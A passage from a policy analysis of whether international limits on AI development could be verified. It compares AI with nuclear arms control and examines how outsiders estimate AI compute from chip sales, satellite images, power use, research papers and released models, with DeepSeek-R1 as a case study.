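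The study's evidence is substantial but weaker in the dead zone than elsewhere. It covers 24 technologies over 29 periods, and the researchers themselves rated the support for their theory as strong in 23 of those periods. Only five periods are in the dead zone, and one of those covers motor vehicles, which states seem never to have seriously tried to limit. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology also get the same scores, with low distinguishability, few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet states agreed to intrusive inspections for chemical weapons and not for biological ones, so something other than the two scores must explain the difference. The data also exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons. Much military AI would fall into that group, so the prediction about AI goes beyond the cases tested.

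How easily AI development can be observed also depends on the rule being enforced. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an observer can tell military from civilian use, but a compute threshold applies to both, so inspectors need to know only how large a training run is. This distinction is easier to make, because very large runs need many chips working together. Daley therefore places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

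It helps much less with integration, where civilian and military work share the same systems. A single cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military, so inspectors who measured one training run could learn about the work of all three. Negotiators faced the same problem with space technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

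### Copies of a finished model

Each additional plutonium bomb requires several more kilograms of plutonium, whereas a state that has trained one AI model can have a thousand copies by the end of the day. A treaty can also require states to destroy their weapons, as the INF Treaty did when the United States and Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. If a state deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not know whether another copy existed.

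This makes late detection much less useful. Daley argues that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. This is the hardest of the six premises to answer, and a strong reason to monitor training as it happens.

The design of a nuclear weapon is also easy to copy. Baker notes that designing and assembling a bomb is simple compared with obtaining the material, which is why the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium. An AI agreement could concentrate on chips for the same reason. Every running copy of a model needs chips, so a state with few chips could not run many copies at once, however many it had stored. But a few copies might be enough for hacking or some kinds of research.

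### Companies and governments

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and add that companies may give too little weight to national interests. Companies are not necessarily harder to observe, because they announce new data centres to investors and new models to customers, which a weapons laboratory would have no reason to do.

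Inspectors also have experience with private industry. IAEA safeguards cover many private nuclear companies, and inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. To protect their trade secrets, chemical companies pressed negotiators to limit those inspections, and AI companies would probably do the same.

Responsibility can be harder to assign for AI development than for a nuclear build-up. A secret stock of plutonium almost certainly belongs to a government, whereas a company might carry out an undeclared training run without its government's knowledge. An observer who found the run would still have to work out whether the state had broken the agreement. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would all have to help implement an agreement, and that each has different secrets and incentives.

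### How long a breach takes

The IAEA plans its inspections around the conversion time, which is how long a state would take to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. The detection time, which is the longest a diversion may go undiscovered, should roughly match it. The IAEA estimates that conversion takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal and as much as a year for low enriched uranium. Baker gives typical inspection intervals of one, three or twelve months. Material that is almost ready for use in a weapon, such as separated plutonium, needs the shortest interval, although a month is still longer than the fastest conversion.

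These intervals rest on pessimistic assumptions. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, unless the IAEA has ruled out secret activities, it assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process and has built all the non-nuclear parts. Baker reports that critics still consider the intervals outdated, because modern technology can enrich uranium significantly faster than when the IAEA set them.

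For AI, inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch a training run, which may last only about a month. If inspectors came every three months, a state could start a run the day after one visit and finish two months before the next. Even monthly visits would leave almost no time to respond, so inspectors would need continuous measurements. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), the IAEA in practice emphasizes its quantity goal more than its timeliness goal. AI inspectors would probably need to put timeliness first, because an exact count of operations is of little use once the model exists.

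With missiles, slow detection can be good enough. Russia secretly developed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States accused it of violating the treaty about five years after development began. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union had before the treaty. A five-year delay would be far more serious in AI, where the five years up to the end of 2026 include the entire period since ChatGPT came out.

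How quickly a state could breach an AI agreement depends on whether it already has enough chips. A state that does could move them from serving customers to training within days, but one that needed a new data centre would usually spend a year or more building it. The claim that a breach can outpace detection therefore applies best to states with large civilian data centres, including the United States and China. Such a state could also make an agreement obsolete without breaking it. Kissinger and Allison warn that negotiations take so long that AI may have advanced considerably before diplomats finish.

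### When nuclear monitoring failed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections but ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA checked declared sites and had little power to look elsewhere. Other countries learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker collects several explanations for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and they doubted that most states could produce bomb material entirely on their own. They also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search widely. Iran, Libya and Syria later exploited the same gap.

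The most significant changes to the IAEA's system came after 1991, according to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024). The agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as sampling for particles. It also introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which inspectors can ask to visit almost any location in a state. But inspectors still need to know where to look, and the IAEA's investigations of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies.

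The IAEA is also cautious about what it can rule out. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material. The narrower conclusion does not mean these states were cheating, since the evaluations often take a long time.

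The failures show that nuclear monitoring is less reliable than people assume when they compare it with AI monitoring. They also show how much inspectors benefited from the slowness of nuclear programmes. Iraq, Libya and Syria all hid facilities from inspectors, but none had built a bomb by the time its programme ended or came to light. An AI monitor that missed an undeclared data centre might not have time to correct the mistake. Early detection also does not guarantee that a programme will be stopped. IAEA inspectors discovered in 1992 that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but diplomacy failed and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

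### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI agreements, but only about rules for training large models on specialised chips. In the scheme Baker considers, mechanisms built into the chips would help show how developers had used them. Baker also asks whether the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations would be any more serious for AI agreements.

Nuclear precedents help answer two objections to inspecting data centres, secrecy and cost. Almost all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. Disclosing the locations of data centres need not be more sensitive than that. Baker's rough estimates from 2023 put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, where the IAEA's verification budget was about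 $150 million in 2022. The number of AI chips has grown enormously since those estimates were made.

If states also object that AI verification has no precedent, one answer is that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI verification system whose powers governments can extend quickly. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has spread slowly because each state had to accept it separately, and many still have not.

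Baker's other recommendation is to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. Most of the optimism about verification depends on such methods, but Baker acknowledges that they have no obvious precedent. Nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what a computer was calculating. States also negotiated nuclear inspections after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how close they could come to war. They might not accept the same burdens for AI while its worst dangers remain disputed.

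The table compares nuclear weapons and AI on each of the six points and gives a verdict on each premise.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI development | Is AI harder to observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Warheads, missiles and kilograms of material | Chips and operations, but not ideas | Yes for research, no for chips |
| Physical traces | Explosions and radioactive particles | Power use, heat and large buildings | Easier to find if large, harder to interpret |
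| Forbidden and permitted uses | Different for missiles, similar for nuclear material | Similar for most purposes | Yes, though less so if the rule concerns size |
| Copying | Each weapon needs its own material | Copies cost almost nothing but need chips to run | Yes |
| Who does the work | Mainly governments | Mainly companies | Not necessarily, but responsibility is less clear |
| Length of a breach | About a week to a year to convert material, usually after years of preparation | Weeks with existing chips, a year or more with a new data centre | Yes for states that already have the chips |

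## What chips, power and buildings reveal

Governments and private researchers can both look for the chips, buildings and electricity that AI development needs, and the researchers publish much of what the public knows. Cleared land is visible a year or more before any chip on the site runs, while heat from the chips appears only once they are running.

### Counting chips

Sales data give the best estimate of the total number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage as the main evidence. In the simplest case, an analyst can estimate how many chips a company sold by dividing its revenue from a chip by the chip's price. But large buyers negotiate, and if they paid 20 percent less than the analyst assumed, they got 25 percent more chips than estimated.

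The counts also show how fast normal growth is. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country doubled the computing power it bought from one year to the next, its purchases would be growing more slowly than global sales, even if the increase alarmed a rival.

Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with data on domestic production and estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Trading partners' records sometimes differ. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but records can also differ because two countries classify or date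 the same shipment differently.

Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for chip imports far above what a country's declared data centres need. A company that stocks up before new export controls take effect would cause the same surge. Imports also give little warning, because chips take about three months to get from sale to use.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is not a listed company, so analysts estimate its output from what its suppliers can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that supplies Huawei, could make 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) a month in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. An estimate based on wafers alone would be too high, because the chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply of it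 in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. These estimates are less certain than those for Nvidia, because an analyst who overlooks one scarce component can be wrong by a large factor.

None of these records show who uses a chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Chinese companies such as Moonshot use chips abroad, which American export rules generally permit, and Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that have reached China leave these out. An accurate count of the chips in China could therefore miss much of the compute available to Chinese developers.

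### Watching a site go up

Buildings usually give more warning than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, and by August 2026 three buildings held computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone watching from the start would have had 20 months' notice of the first chips and almost three years' notice of the rest.

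GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that data centers take from just over one year to 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in just over four months, when the industry would consider 16 months very impressive. A rival would therefore often get a year's warning, but could not count on it.

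Early in construction, a data centre can look like any other large building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to tell them apart. A building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A data centre has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and usually a substation nearby, though a substation may instead belong to a neighbouring factory. Builders tend to install this equipment after the roof and walls, so an analyst may watch a building for months before knowing what it is for.

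Images are particularly useful for checking what a company or government has said. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a rival who saw the images would have had reason not to expect the site to open on the date first announced.

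The same kind of check exposed a breach in Memphis, where xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing turbines after public complaints. By October, a satellite image showed 12, fewer than the 15 its new permit allowed.

Sites that nobody has mentioned are much harder to find. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements or social media, then looks for the building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings look too generic. Governments have better satellites and can add signals intelligence, so they can probably find more than public researchers can.

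### From fans to megawatts

Cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing a building can support, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type, size and number of fans, and multiply the two. They then subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment.

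At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two fans each came to 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, Epoch AI first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to detect when a site doubles in size, but not to tell whether a site is 20 percent over a limit.

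The method does not work on some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as the chips in each building use more power.

Outsiders also look for signs that a finished building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in the images, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so the analysts concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May, they could see the streaks, and cars were parked outside.

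Thermal cameras might answer this question more directly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging especially promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. In March 2026 SatVu, which sells thermal images, launched a satellite that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. The company says such images can show which cooling systems and substations are running under load, according to DataCentreNews UK, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Heat would also give no advance warning, and cryptocurrency mines produce a lot of it too.

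### What 150 megawatts could be

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025 and needed about 300 MW. That is about 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 chips of that generation would need about 150 MW.

A power draw of 150 MW is not enough to show that a site holds AI chips. A steelworks that melts scrap uses very roughly 500 kWh of electricity per tonne, so one that made 2.5 million tonnes a year would draw about 140 MW on average. An analyst could easily tell a steelworks from a data centre in a photograph. An ordinary data centre is harder to rule out, because it has similar fans, generators and a substation, and large ones can also draw more than 100 MW. Comparing the amount of cooling with the size of the building helps to distinguish ordinary data centres from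 AI ones. Epoch AI noticed that one of the three zones at Horinger lacked the cooling typical of AI work.

An observer who knows that the site holds AI chips must still work out which ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the power of a whole site at about 1.3 times its IT power. The table uses this ratio to compare Colossus with two newer sites, Horinger and Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power.

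| Site | Compute | IT power | IT power per H100e | What a 150 MW site with the same chips would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 H100e | About 230 MW | 1.2 kW | 100,000 H100e |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 136,000 H100e |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 55,000 H100e |

Colossus 2 gets about a third more compute from each megawatt than Colossus. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by 34 percent a year, so estimates that keep using the 2025 ratio of compute to power would increasingly understate the compute at new American sites. The same ratio would overstate the compute at Horinger by a factor of almost two, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

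These errors add to the uncertainty about the power itself. Suppose satellite images suggest that a site has 115 MW of IT power, but the true figure could be anywhere from 82 to 162 MW. If the observer does not know whose chips are inside, the site could hold anywhere from 39,000 to 190,000 H100e. Knowing the owner narrows this range a lot, since Huawei, for example, is unlikely to run Nvidia's newest chips in its own data centre.

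Electricity use could also put an upper limit on estimates of how much training a site has done. A 150 MW site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and use about 104 GWh. A site that used half as much energy in that time, with the same chips and efficiency, could not have completed the run. Small runs are much harder to notice. A run at the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 1.5 MW for the same 29 days.

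Plans for a grid connection can appear before the chips arrive. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking the site of a future 150 MW substation for xAI. By May 2025, it reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. Local air-quality permits often list backup generators, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Plans also change, and many countries publish far fewer of these documents.

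A foreign government without such documents might try to obtain grid data through espionage, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. It would need readings from the right part of the grid, because a new 150 MW site would add less than 0.02 percent to China's average electrical load of more than 1,000 GW, too little to notice in the national total.

### How much of the build-up outsiders have found

For their 2025 study, Pilz and colleagues collected public information on more than 500 AI supercomputers that, when they started operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. By comparing their total with chip production and sales, they estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But they covered about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

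The United States had about 75 percent of the performance in this dataset and China about 15 percent. Because so much data is missing, these shares could be wrong if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, although the researchers thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. The later customs-based estimate of 72 and 10 percent gives some support to the American figure, but it measures where chips have ended up since 2022, which is slightly different.

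Satellite-based research has since found much more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By early December, the database had grown to 96 sites and an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total is also an estimate, so nobody knows precisely how much compute the database is missing.

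Coverage of China is much worse. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated data on China's AI clusters as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information.

By a rough comparison, most of China's AI computing capacity remains unlocated. Epoch AI's estimates, which include smuggled chips, imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Horinger's 81,000 H100e in August 2026 would be about 4 percent of that older total and a smaller share of the current one. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since much of it could be in data centres below 100 MW, which Epoch AI often misses even in countries that publish more.

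Coverage also has gaps in time. If one satellite image dates from June and the next from November, analysts have to guess what happened in August. Globaia's chart draws a straight line between the two, which is reasonable for a building site but would hide a sudden jump.

### What a national sprint would need

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run an all-out US national project could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' AI resources and spend 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $244 billion a year, the same share as at the peak of the Apollo programme. They concluded that the project could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a single run by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

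They reached this figure in two ways. First, they calculated how much computing three years of spending would buy if chips' performance per dollar improved by 30 percent a year, and got 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a 100-day run. Then they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, and got about 27 million H100e and roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The two results agree fairly well, though both methods assume that chip production keeps growing and that a war over Taiwan does not interrupt it.

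Berg and Ho estimated that these chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. This is probably much too low. It comes to 0.27 kW per H100e, less than a third of the figure for Colossus 2. Part of the difference comes from the more efficient chips they expected by 2027. But they also scaled the power down for 40 percent utilisation, and a chip that achieves 40 percent of its peak speed still draws most of its full power. Without that factor, the estimate rises to 18.5 GW. Projected spending gives a similar figure. Three years of it would come to about $730 billion, enough to pay for 19 GW at Epoch AI's current estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

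A sprint on this scale would need 18.5 GW, more than the combined IT power of every large AI site that outsiders have found (15.1 GW across the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database). Berg and Ho thought the United States could supply the 7.4 GW in their scenario from gas plants already planned for 2027, but they counted only 8.8 GW from those plants, less than half of what this sprint would need. The government would have to take power from other users or add so many turbines and transmission lines that the electricity industry would almost certainly notice. Developers could divide the training run among several locations, as Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do when power runs short. This would avoid building one huge site, but it would not reduce the number of chips or the total amount of electricity.

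China could not match such a project soon. It would need more than 13 times the compute it had at the end of 2025, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. If China began a sprint on this scale, an unexpected increase in its supply of chips or memory would be an earlier sign than new power stations.

A smaller sprint could need almost no construction. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling American companies' existing chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute. They thought this alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Satellite images would show the same buildings as before, though the project would still need time for trial runs and somebody might leak the plan.

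### What the chips are doing

A site's computing capacity limits what it could have trained. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, somewhat less than the largest known run of mid-2025. Lower-precision arithmetic might double this. A government that heard a rumour of a 10²⁸ FLOP run there could safely dismiss it, unless the run had lasted for years or used other sites as well. But the estimate does not show that Horinger has trained any model.

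According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, as part of a project that could eventually use about a gigawatt. People familiar with the plans said the chips were for serving users and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on them. If DeepSeek later used them for training, the fans, generators and substation would look the same, so a rival would have to decide whether to believe unnamed sources about the company's intentions.

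Detailed electricity readings might help a little to distinguish training from inference, because customer demand drops at night while training runs continue. However, operators can fill the quiet hours with other work, and a developer that uses AI agents for its own research may keep its inference chips busy all night. Satellite images can't replace these readings, because a spinning fan shows only that something inside the building is producing heat.

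Outsiders may not know whose work a data center is running. Epoch AI notes that the terms under which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute at a particular site are often secret. A military customer could rent part of the same building without changing anything on the roof.

Photographs like those of xAI's turbines could help check a limit on the number of large data centres or a rough cap on their power. If the limit applied to training runs, outsiders would also need to know what the chips were calculating.

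## What research, people, money and released models reveal

A state can speed up its AI development without new buildings or chips if its researchers find better methods or let AI do more of the research. Satellites would miss this, but outsiders can also study published papers, researchers' job changes, companies' reported spending, governments' announced plans, and released models, which they can test. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is the best test so far of how well outsiders interpret such evidence.

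### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

Much about the company was already public. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study from early 2025, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022. The only other Chinese companies with that many were four big technology firms. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview that he had the chips and the budget to pursue artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, a preview of R1 in November, and V3, the base model for R1, in December. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which published *DeepSeek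 Debates*, had been writing about the company for months.

According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised by DeepSeek. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. What the intelligence agencies knew is secret, so they may have noticed DeepSeek without explaining to anyone why it mattered. In written testimony to Congress, Fist (2025) said the government lacked people with the technical skill to judge foreign models. Its first reaction therefore relied on DeepSeek's own account of what R1 could do.

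DeepSeek's model was surprising mostly because a Chinese company had built it. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials that it was probably four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek's model appeared five months later, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, which was within that range, but OpenAI had expected the first rival to be American. CSIS also found that DeepSeek's technical gains fitted existing trends and that only their Chinese origin was unexpected. Someone who followed the trends could have predicted roughly when such a model would appear, but a government worried about a particular rival also needs to know which country will build it.

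AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of plans to deter a sprint by threatening sabotage, uses R1 to argue that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. It recommends also watching algorithms, model architectures and training data. R1 only partly supports this argument, because DeepSeek had published most of its methods and Washington mainly lacked people who could read the papers and understand their implications. A government that missed an open company's progress would do worse against a secret one, which would publish no papers.

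### What R1 cost, and on which chips

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, the figure that drew most attention. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated clearly that the estimate left out earlier research and experiments, but many people overlooked this.

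Outsiders could check whether the figure was plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours of pretraining, each chip would have had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts this at around 23 percent of an H800's peak at the precision DeepSeek used. That is an ordinary rate, so the chips could have done the work in the time claimed. The check still relies on DeepSeek's own report of the number of tokens, though anyone can count the parameters of a published model.

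DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, eight months after releasing R1. Its updated paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has established how many chips it owned. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that it had 50,000 chips from the same Nvidia generation as the H800, according to CSIS. The estimate includes at least 10,000 H100s, which the United States bans from export to China, and $1.63 billion in spending on servers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that estimated stock. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the ban, while Nvidia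 said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. A senior White House official later claimed that DeepSeek had trained models on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. China Economic Review's *Staying ahead in the race* notes that the original report didn't explain how DeepSeek would have obtained them.

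DeepSeek's methods are evidence about its hardware too. The H800 has slower connections to other chips than the H100, and the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's techniques suit slow connections. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to invent them. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V3 on H800s, as it claimed, though it may also have owned better chips.

### Papers and people

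A published method shows what a developer could do some months before publication. DeepSeek described nearly all its innovations in detail, and American researchers soon reproduced some of the results. CSIS found that American companies had already discovered some of these techniques and kept them secret. An observer who judged progress by papers would therefore have overestimated DeepSeek relative to its American rivals.

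If researchers suddenly stop publishing, that can be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. He was right, but the physicists had begun withholding papers about two years earlier. AI companies also keep discoveries to themselves for commercial reasons. After January 2025 DeepSeek and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely disappeared from public view apart from a few product updates. That might have looked like a state takeover, but in September they published the training costs of their R1 model in *Nature*. Silence would be stronger evidence if researchers at several competing companies stopped publishing at about the same time, because one company's business strategy could not explain it.

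Papers also show where researchers work. If leading researchers from several companies moved to one laboratory, especially one owned by the state, a rival would have reason to suspect a national project. But a new affiliation may not appear in print until months after the move, or ever if the new laboratory publishes nothing. Researchers also move for ordinary reasons. Reuters has reported that DeepSeek attracted some of China's best researchers because it was one of the few companies there with a large cluster of A100 chips.

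Observers can also miss a breakthrough by tracking the wrong researchers. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five public papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions. An observer who tracked only scientists returning from America would have missed most of the team.

### Money and government orders

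Spending shows how much research a developer can afford, but little about what it is building. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on compute for research and development when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. Epoch AI compared this with the estimated cost of training their published models and found that the final training runs made up less than half of the spending at both companies. A budget far larger than a developer's known models would require is therefore normal, and does not mean that the developer has a secret model. Such figures also tend to come late or not at all, because a listed company reports money it has already spent and a secret state programme would report nothing.

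A small budget isn't proof of slow progress either. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Developers with little compute can partly make up for the shortage by using what they have more efficiently, as DeepSeek did.

Government plans may come years in advance, but they are vague. China's 2017 national AI strategy called for major breakthroughs by 2025, and CSIS considers DeepSeek the kind of achievement it called for. The strategy gave more than seven years' notice but did not indicate which company would succeed or how. Local policy offered a better clue. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, refunds developers up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year for computing costs, enough for about six training runs like V3's at DeepSeek's assumed rent. The Cipher Brief argues that analysts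 following such policies would have paid more attention to the city's companies. However, the programme was also open to other developers, most of whom did not build anything like R1.

Government interest can also follow a company's success. Xi Jinping met Liang and other technology executives in February 2025, four weeks after R1 came out. CNAS describes China's approach to artificial general intelligence as a messy mixture, in which the technology is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. A foreign government that looked only at the most ambitious official statements could easily mistake this for a sprint towards it.

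### A released model is a lower bound

A released model shows the minimum its developer can build. The developer may already have a better model that it is still testing, cannot afford to run for millions of customers, or wants to keep secret. American officials heard about OpenAI's first reasoning model before its release, but a foreign observer who relied on public models would have underestimated OpenAI's capabilities.

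Most of the best Chinese models are open for anyone to download and run, while customers can use the best American models only through the developer. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates that the open Chinese models are three to six months behind the American ones, or about seven months behind in Epoch AI's broader comparison. Epoch AI's capability scores from September 2026 put the gap between the two countries' best public models at a little over four months. The estimates differ because they use different tests and models, but they all leave out models that only the developer can use. Carlos Perez, a security researcher whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, warns that China has such models and that outsiders know little about their abilities.

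Delays before release can make the real gap between American and Chinese developers much larger or smaller than the public one. Suppose Chinese developers release comparable models four months after American developers do. If American developers finish their models three months before release and Chinese developers release theirs at once, the real gap is seven months. If only the Chinese developers wait three months, it is one month. Outsiders would see a four-month gap in both cases, so each government could assume whichever real gap fit its fears.

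A good model can also make its developer look more capable than it is. Early DeepSeek models often answered that they were ChatGPT, which CSIS treats as strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could have done so by accident, because the internet is full of text written by ChatGPT. If it did copy deliberately, V3 and R1 still show the capabilities it had, but they exaggerate how quickly it could have progressed without an American model to learn from.

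Fist wants a government team that would predict the abilities of unreleased models from published research, code and other clues, so that officials would not first learn of those abilities from the news. Such a team would have had plenty of clues about DeepSeek.

### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years. The table shows this figure for two published estimates of g.

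| Years from now | Efficiency rises 3x a year | Efficiency rises 6x a year |
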